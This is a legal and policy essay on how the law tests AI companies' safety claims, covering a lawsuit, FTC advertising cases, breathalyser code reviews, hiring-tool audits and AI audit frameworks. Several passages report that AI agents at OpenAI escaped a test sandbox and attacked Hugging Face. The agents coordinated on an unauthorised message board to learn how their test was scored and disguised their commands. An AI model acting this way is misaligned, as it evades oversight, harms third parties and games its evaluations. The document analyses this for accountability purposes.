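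Much of the argument about alignment may turn out to be irrelevant. Nobody can yet guarantee an aligned model, and Bonta's main accusation is about containment. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight. OpenAI can justify removing safeguards for some tests, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could. But removing them gave OpenAI even more reason to make sure the sandbox was secure.

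### What is admitted and what needs proof

Bonta makes his allegations "on information and belief", meaning the state thinks they are true but may not know them first-hand. He will have to prove that the disputed ones are more likely true than not, which is the ordinary civil standard.

| Issue | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What the state would still have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | Its AI escaped a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face | That OpenAI's own practices made this unlawful |
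| Foreseeability | Misalignment is a challenge known to every major lab | That OpenAI should have expected an escape from this environment |
| Earlier signs | It learned of the attack from Hugging Face | That there were warnings, and that it ignored or missed them |
| Other incidents | More than 80 losses of control in testing, by Bonta's account | What happened in each and how dangerous it was |
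| Assurances | It has taken further steps since July | That its earlier statements were likely to mislead the public |
| Continuing danger | More capable models are harder to supervise | That the new safeguards leave an unreasonable risk |

The second column is best supported in the first row, where OpenAI announced the facts itself. The figure of 80 comes from the state's description of what the company told it, and the context may make it less damaging. Strengthening safeguards after the attack isn't an admission that the old ones were deficient, although a jury may read it as one.

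If the state wins, the judge will have to write an injunction clear enough for the defendant to know what would break it. "Keep your models aligned" would not be clear enough, for the reasons shown by the example of the bank's assistant. An order to disconnect certain tests from the internet, or to have a person on duty who can stop them, would be much easier to enforce, but it could quickly become outdated as the models and tests change.

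The advocacy groups allege that the five companies know their systems "do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions", which is almost a textbook definition of misalignment. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want further development halted, a simpler and far more drastic remedy. A judge could tell whether a company had obeyed such an order, at least if the order defined "development" carefully. But as private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, a requirement that doesn't apply to the attorney general.

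## Published safety figures and assurances: substantiation, deception and puffery

SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk. A company that advertises 98% accuracy, or tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers, has to comply with general advertising law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US-wide ban on deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, whether or not the company meant to mislead.

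### Evidence before the claim

An advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Lawyers call the supporting evidence substantiation. The FTC set out the rule in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. A company can break the rule even if its claim is true. If a developer advertises in March that its chatbot refuses 99% of harmful requests but doesn't properly test it until April, the March advertisement was unsubstantiated even if the chatbot scores 99.2%.

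If an advertisement mentions a type of proof, such as "clinical tests show", the company must have that proof. Otherwise the FTC decides how much evidence is needed by considering the type of claim, the product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one, the cost of the evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. A developer therefore needs less evidence to say that its chatbot writes good limericks than to say that the chatbot recognises the signs of an overdose.

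For health and safety claims, the FTC often requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence". It generally defines this as tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The definition resembles the *Daubert* standard, but judges apply *Daubert* to evidence offered in court, while the FTC looks at the evidence the company had when the advertisement ran. For a drug, the accepted method is usually a randomised trial, but AI has fewer settled methods. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects companies to need information about how a model was trained and tested, but notes that the standard is still developing.

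Customers who sue don't always benefit from the rule that advertisers must have evidence for their claims. In California, only government lawyers can demand that evidence, and a private plaintiff has to prove that the claim is false. A company that never tested its claim may therefore lose a case brought by the state but win one brought by a customer who can't prove the claim false.

### Puffery

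Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it as fact, and it needs no substantiation. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but that Papa John's had turned it into a factual claim by running it alongside advertisements that compared its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim influenced buyers' choices.

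| Invented statement | Can anyone test it? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | No | Puffery |
| "Robust safety" | Only against a standard for "robust" | Usually puffery, unless the context gives it a definite meaning |
| "The safest chatbot for teenagers" | Yes, if there is an accepted way to compare chatbots | Disputed |
| "98% accurate" | Yes | Factual claim that needs evidence |

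The puffery defense can reward vagueness. Suppose two developers have equally safe chatbots, and one publishes a 98% pass rate while the other advertises "robust safety". Regulators can check the figure, but the second claim may be too vague to prove false. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the first developer to replace its figure with a similarly general claim.

The legal advantage of vague claims has limits. Hospitals and other large customers often want figures before they buy. Readers would probably take "robust safety" next to a chart of test scores as a summary of the chart, which would make it a factual claim. Courts can also rule on whether a system is "robust" if they have to, as Mr Justice Fraser did in the Horizon case, although that took two experts and thousands of fault records. An honest company may be safest publishing the number with its conditions, since a narrow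 claim is easier to substantiate than a broad one.

### Accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Workado sold a tool that labels text as human or AI-written. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate and trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had taken the underlying model from the internet. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting AI-written academic text and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% was their result for academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and similar writing but never tested it on such text.

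The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their model's best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC was accusing Workado of applying a number to the wrong kind of text, but its own press release also misapplied a number. It reported the 53.2% detection rate as an overall "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" of 53%, which it attributed to independent testing. The students who did the testing were independent of Workado, but they had built the model.

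If both lower figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly identified about 96% of the human ones. A coin toss, to which the FTC compared the tool, would wrongly flag half of them. A student accused of cheating would care most about those false alarms. The 53.2% matters more to a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will be detected, which is the use the FTC had in mind. Workado's claim was far too high for both users.

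IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, boasted that its accuracy was among the highest on the market and that its software had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC brought a case against the company, alleging that in tests by the standards institute NIST, none of its algorithms ranked among the 100 best as of December 2023 and their error rates differed between demographic groups. "Among the highest" might have passed as puffery in a market without a public ranking. "Zero bias" is almost impossible to substantiate, because any finite test could miss a small difference.

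Evolv sold AI-based weapons scanners to schools and claimed they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless items. The claim contains no number, but testing it requires measuring both the share of weapons missed and the share of harmless items flagged. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv replied that the case was about its past marketing, not about whether its scanners were useful.

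### "Severe" errors per 100,000 of what?

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. Healthcare Dive reported that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which are the same rate. Texas settled with the company in September 2024. The settlement defines a hallucination as an output that is "incorrect or misleading", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. That definition covers a misspelt street name as well as an invented allergy, so the advertised rate depends heavily on which errors count as severe and who decides.

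"Per 100,000" also doesn't specify what the company counted. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would allow up to 54 severe errors. One per 100,000 sentences would allow up to 1,080 if each summary had 20 sentences. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300,000 independent checks without a severe error to support either version of the claim, and the checkers would have to notice every one.

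Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that Pieces had "made deceptive claims". The settlement was more cautious, alleging that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and "may have violated" the state's consumer law. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its rate and told The HIPAA Journal that the press release misrepresented the agreement.

The agreement requires Pieces to explain what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. Pieces could keep advertising the same rate if it explained the rate properly, though Texas law still prohibits a false figure. The agreement's approach suits a dispute about definitions. A hospital with its own experts could use the explanation, but it would help a patient less, because patients never see the advertisement.

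| Company | Main remedy | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Workado | Have evidence for any claim about how well the product works, and describe that evidence online | 20 years from August 2025 |
| IntelliVision | Test competently before making claims about accuracy or bias | 20 years from January 2025 |
| Evolv | Stop making misleading claims, and let certain schools cancel their contracts | Permanent court order |
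| Pieces | Explain its metrics or have an auditor substantiate them | 5 years from September 2024, unless Texas ends it early |

None of the four companies had to pay a penalty. Workado must post its description within a day of making a claim, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025). This requirement may be the most useful of these remedies, because it lets a competitor or customer check the claim without waiting for an investigation.

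The FTC can also withdraw its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, after the Trump administration told it to review orders that burden AI innovation. The FTC's case page for Workado showed no such step in January 2026. Workado's order also looks less likely to be withdrawn than Rytr's was. Rytr had offered a tool that customers could use to write fake reviews, and Andrew Ferguson voted against that order as a commissioner. He approved the Workado order as chairman. Evolv's order came from a federal court, so the FTC can't cancel it on its own.

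### Florida v. OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. His claims include defective design, negligence and public nuisance, but much of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns what the company told the public. Florida's consumer law requires him to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The table sorts some of the statements he challenges by how easily a court could test them.

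| Statement | Type | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Slogan | Very little |
| "Built with safety in mind" | Slogan | Evidence that nobody considered safety |
| A "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Mostly exaggeration | Expert-level tasks, if a court takes it literally |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Partly measurable | Which protections a new teenage user gets, and how often they work |
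| ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks | Measurable | The same tasks, with human results for comparison |

"Built with safety in mind" comes from OpenAI's page on parental controls, and News From The States reports that Uthmeier opens the complaint with a screenshot of it. His best target is probably the statement about teenagers, because "by default" suggests that the protections work without anyone switching them on. Uthmeier alleges that the free version doesn't verify users' ages and that parents get alerts only if they link their account to their child's, and even then only in limited situations. OpenAI could answer that "helps keep" is a weaker promise than "keeps", and that some protections work without a linked account. A court could at least test the statement by checking what happens when a 14-year-old starts using the product.

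Uthmeier argues that ChatGPT is unreliable, citing a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. The study is useful evidence against a general impression that ChatGPT can be trusted with anything, but it does little to disprove the claim about data science, because it tested several assistants on other tasks. He also complains that the advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to the notice in the chat window telling users to check important information, though a customer might not see it until after subscribing.

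Uthmeier goes beyond advertising copy and treats ChatGPT's use of "I" and its emotional language as false representations that it has human characteristics. OpenAI could reply that most users know they are talking to a machine. Uthmeier argues that young users may not fully understand the difference between a machine and a person, and that even people who do may think the machine is conscious.

He repeats the Raines' allegation that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o in one week, and adds that the team responsible for catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed". To prove deception, he needs a public statement that was misleading because the evaluation was so short. He alleges that OpenAI falsely represented its safety testing as "adequate", but quotes no advertisement saying how long the testing took. A week might be enough for some tests and far too little for others. If the week was mainly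 for tests of catastrophic risks, it is also weak evidence of how OpenAI tested conversations with teenagers.

He argues more specifically that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extensive expert evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. OpenAI can respond that it rated GPT-4o medium risk. It told The Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff.

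In his fraudulent misrepresentation claim, Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Fraud in Florida generally requires actual knowledge that a statement was false, but "should have known" is enough for civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation under the consumer law. Evidence that fails to prove fraud could therefore still lead to large penalties for OpenAI.

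So far the rulings have been about where to hear the case. Breckenridge (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* that by July the case was in federal court and Florida wanted it returned to state court. Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* that OpenAI opposed the move, but a federal judge sent the case back in September. That ruling did not decide whether any statement was deceptive.

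On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), he wants, among other things, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy. An order not to misrepresent a product mostly repeats existing law. A ban on the word "safe" would be clearer, but it would also prohibit true statements and harmless slogans, and OpenAI would have a strong free-speech objection. Workado's order avoids both problems by allowing any claim the company has evidence for.

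### What companies tell investors

A false or misleading statement breaches US securities law only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If an event may never happen, courts weigh both its probability and the size of its effect. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 2% chance of a safety failure that would halve its value. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the risk could be material even though the failure is unlikely.

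In an ordinary fraud suit, investors also have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said the company had overstated the safety and abilities of its self-driving technology. Many of the statements concerned future plans, and the judge found that the shareholders had not adequately alleged fraud over the rest. When a company first sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over a material falsehood in its registration statement, the main offering document, without proving intent. The legal protection for forecasts accompanied by proper warnings doesn't cover initial public offerings.

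Courts usually treat statements such as "safety is our top priority" as puffery in investor cases too. That defence is weaker if the company knows a specific fact that contradicts its reassurance. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, Boeing assured the public that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US investment markets, an internal review had found that the plane's flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. A second MAX crashed in March 2019. In 2022 the commission ordered Boeing to pay $200 million and its former chief executive $1 million for misleading investors. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. Investors had just seen a crash and wanted to know whether the plane had a problem, so they had reason to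 read Boeing's assurance as more than a slogan.

Companies also publish long lists of risks, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A warning that something could happen may mislead if it has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the federal appeals court in San Francisco allowed investors to sue over those reports but dismissed their claims about vaguer statements on privacy. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

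A developer would face a similar argument if it warned investors that its models "could" escape a test environment after one had already done so. It might reply that the escape was too minor to be material. The court would then have to examine what the model did, what the developer knew when it wrote the warning, and how many similar incidents it had left out.

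## "Audited" and "independent": who checked what against which criteria

The law requires an outside accountant to audit a listed company's accounts, so investors don't have to rely on the company's own claims. Few laws require the same of AI developers, but developers increasingly use the same vocabulary. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who is not responsible for it. Its value depends on what was audited, the criteria used, what the auditor could see, how independent the auditor was, and how much assurance the auditor gives.

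| | Audit of company accounts | Invented audit of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Last year's accounts | Version 4, in English only |
| Criteria | Accounting standards from an outside body | The developer's own safety policy |
| Access | Ledgers, bank records and staff | The public website |
| Independence | The company pays, but the law restricts what else the auditor may do for it | The developer chose and paid the auditor, and could edit the report |
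| Assurance | Reasonable | Not stated |

The developer could still truthfully say that an outside firm had audited its chatbot.

### What accountants promise

Accountants offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they test records, confirm balances with banks and examine the company's controls. They then give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. They conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement, meaning one big enough to affect a reader's decisions.

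Neither level has an official percentage, but invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose one company in five has a serious fault and auditors never raise a false alarm. If a thorough audit finds 90% of the faults, about 2% of the companies with clean reports are still faulty. If a limited review finds 30% of them, the figure is about 15%, not much better than the 20% expected without any review.

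Since the 1970s, accountants have written about an "expectation gap" between the assurance an audit gives and the assurance readers think it gives. Many people take a clean report to mean that a company is well run and free of fraud. An English judge rejected part of this idea in 1896, when he called an auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". In a 1993 study in New Zealand, Brenda Porter attributed about a third of the gap to unreasonable expectations, half to standards that required too little of auditors, and the rest to auditors who fell short of the standards. Explaining audits better would address only the unreasonable expectations.

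### Two reviews of one breath-testing machine

The choice of criteria can matter as much as the level of assurance. In the 2000s New Jersey was replacing its old breathalysers with the Alcotest, a computerised model made by Draeger. Driving with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is an offence there however well the person drives, so the machine's reading can be enough to convict. Twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest's reliability.

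In *State v. Chun*, a New Jersey Supreme Court case about a breath-testing machine, a retired judge heard four months of evidence. He had to rely on black-box tests, in which technicians give the machine samples of known strength and check its readings, because Draeger, the manufacturer, had refused to disclose the source code. After Draeger joined the case in 2007, the court allowed a review of the code but limited it to whether the software could "reliably analyze, record and report" test results.

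The drivers' lawyers hired Base One Technologies, and Draeger hired SysTest Labs. Base One applied a broader criterion than the court's. *Secret Breathalyzer Source Code Has 19,400 Errors* (Webster, 2009) quotes Base One's finding that the software would not pass US industry standards for development and testing, and so had to be considered "unreliable and untested". According to the defence side's *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, SysTest agreed that the code was not well written and followed no defined coding standard. But Draeger and the state argued that most of the alleged flaws were matters of style and did not make the readings wrong.

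Whether the machine's method of averaging was an error depended on the criterion, and no programming standard could have settled the question. The machine takes a series of readings during each breath, averages the first two, averages the result with the third, and so on. Suppose the readings are 0.072, 0.078, 0.082 and 0.084. Their ordinary average is 0.079, but the machine's method gives 0.081, because the last reading counts for half. Since the machine drops the third decimal place, this could turn a legal 0.07 into an illegal 0.08. Schneier's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* reports that the review for the defence listed the method as an error. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), Justice Hoens agreed that it was not a true average. She nevertheless held that it was appropriate, because the end of a breath contains the deepest lung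 air, which best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

Another flaw was real. The machine measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. If the first two breaths give results too far apart, the driver gives a third, making six measurements, but the program had room for only four. It could then overlook the second fuel-cell measurement. Here is an invented example:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
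|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.082 | 0.083 |

The first breath is out of line with the others, so the machine should report the lowest measurement from the second and third. That is 0.079, which the machine should truncate to 0.07. Instead it would report 0.08.

Draeger's own expert found this error, and the company's programmer admitted making it. Access to the code therefore mattered more here than whom the auditor worked for. Black-box tests could easily have missed the error, because a simulator that supplies the same vapour every time would rarely trigger a third test.

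Hoens found that this was the only one of the four main disputed features that could produce a wrong report. The court held that the Alcotest was scientifically reliable, subject to conditions. A report needed two valid tests that agreed within a set tolerance, which the state had doubled in its latest software. The state had to recalculate every result that was based on three breaths. It also had to show that the machine used was working properly, and that its operator was qualified and had followed the official procedure. A reading over the limit could then prove guilt by itself. Future versions of the software had to print their version number on each report, and the state had to give detailed public notice of changes.

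The court declined to require any programming standard. That was reasonable for a machine whose results technicians can check against known samples and whose code both sides had examined. But standards are also meant to prevent faults that reviewers miss, and Hoens's confidence that the review had revealed the errors was hard to test.

Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013) reports that in 2013 the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected a claim that the state had not carried out the 2008 order. In 2018 the court considered a more serious problem outside the code. Allegations that a police sergeant had skipped a temperature check when calibrating the machines cast doubt on more than 20,000 tests. The court held that results obtained without the check were inadmissible. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* records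 that when the state later began replacing the machine with a new model, it had to return to the court because the earlier ruling covered only the old one.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, covered employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it, and tell candidates that they use the software.

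The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share of the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio. (If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.) In this invented example, the tool screens 1,800 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
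| White men | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 500 | 140 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 400 | 112 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black women | 300 | 54 | 18% | 0.60 |

The overall ratio is 0.83 for women and 0.82 for Black applicants. Both are above 0.8, the level below which US federal guidelines generally treat a difference as a sign of discrimination. The city's rules require combined categories of race and sex because only those show how badly Black women do.

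Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has met the audit requirement, although it may have broken discrimination law. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, since a program that chose people at random would have ratios close to 1.

Employers initially decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that says its recruiters give the tool's score and the CV equal weight can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders can't see how the recruiters decide.

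For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found audits for 18 and notices to candidates for 13. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs aren't covered. But the published audits are a poor sample, because employers whose tools have bad ratios have the strongest reason to decide that they are exempt.

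The city agency that enforces the law did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting reports that the agency has agreed to adopt most of his recommendations.

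### METR's six days at OpenAI

Developers of the most advanced AI models usually decide whether an outside review happens. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of the review.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The three reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

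The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the main model involved. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, the company invited the investigators back and shared a much fuller set. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had sent each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

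AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts because reading them by hand would have taken too long. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR noticed errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had lied. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that the attacking agents had disguised, though the examples METR found were small tests.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned response. The report could therefore help California prove what happened in its suit against OpenAI, but it is of little use in judging whether the company's precautions were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader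 inquiry METR wants, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and could take months.

METR took no payment, although it accepted credits worth about $400,000 to run its analysis on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms of the work. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where it said so. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting decisions. An unpaid evaluator can face pressure to go easy on a company to keep its access, much as a financial auditor may go easy on a client to keep the fee.

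A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. OpenAI deserves some credit for sharing unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way. But a company that chooses the questions can leave out those that pose the most legal risk to it.

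Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

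Both sides have understandable interests. A developer has to control who shares details that could help an attacker or a competitor, while an evaluator that hears only from approved staff may miss what the company would rather not discuss. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act, but private evaluators are not among the listed recipients. An agreement that states in advance which employees may speak to the evaluator, and about what, would make a dispute like this one less likely.

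### Levels of assurance for AI

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and several dozen co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an AI audit deserves (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. They consider this the best of current practice. At the second level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential material, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels.

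A financial auditor can detect a false bank balance by writing to the bank, but an AI auditor often has no such outside source, because the developer holds almost all the records of how its model behaved in training and internal use. The scale is therefore more useful than a statement that an independent party did an audit. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to expire when its assumptions stop holding, for instance after a major update.

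They recommend rules on auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and a body to check the auditors. Their model is the US accounting regulator that Congress created in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite clean audits. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about as much from Enron for consulting and other work as for the audit.

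### The White House timetable

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

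News reports differ on what the auditors will examine. According to Mascellino, they will assess whether the companies' controls are working. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These are different because a control can work when a model does not behave as intended, such as when a monitor catches a model trying to hack another company.

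The companies agreed on dates in December. By the end of that month, each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

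The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. An experienced auditor could help them write better ones, but would then be checking its own work. If each company writes its own standards, clean reports could also mean very different things. One company might require staff to review every security alert within an hour, and another might allow a week. Both could pass, but under the second rule the two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face could have ended before anyone reviewed an alert.

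NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has recommended that auditors test a company's claims and also apply substantive criteria that don't depend on those claims. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice alongside a company's own policies. Both approaches require somebody to write down the outside criteria, and publishing them would let others judge them. In August the administration would not say whether it would publish a separate framework for voluntary reviews of AI models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

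A company has good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how a monitor detects an attack. But it can publish the rule that staff must review alerts within an hour without revealing which behaviour triggers an alert. The auditors will report to a board committee, so outsiders may see their findings only if the company releases them or a court orders disclosure.

### Whether an audit should limit liability

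A company that pays for an audit may want some legal protection in return. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given AI developers certified by an approved private body some protection in injury lawsuits, but it did not become law.

Supporters of such protection can argue that voluntary audits need an incentive, particularly since an unfavourable report could become a plaintiff's best evidence. Auditors can also find a problem before anyone gets hurt, while a lawsuit usually comes afterwards. A jury that knows how an accident happened may also overestimate how easy it was to foresee.

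The main objection to capping an audited developer's liability is that it can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer could spend $3 million to remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected saving is $10 million, so the measure is worth buying. If an audit capped the developer's liability at $200 million, the developer's expected saving would fall to $2 million, and it would save money by skipping the measure. A cap would therefore be safe only if the auditor insisted on such measures.

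Auditors also miss faults. In the earlier example, 15% of the companies with a clean limited-assurance report had a serious fault. If the report made those companies immune from lawsuits, people injured by the faults would bear the loss, although they had no say in choosing the auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection that would shield auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. This would help small evaluators that can't afford a lawsuit, but complete immunity would go too far, because the threat of liability also makes auditors careful. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

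A better compromise for developers might be a presumption of reasonable care. It would apply only to the version and risks the auditor had examined, and a plaintiff could rebut it by showing that the criteria were too weak or that the company had misled the auditor. It would not affect strict liability for a defective product. Courts could apply the presumption only if they could see the criteria and the auditor's findings, and the six companies have not committed to publishing either.
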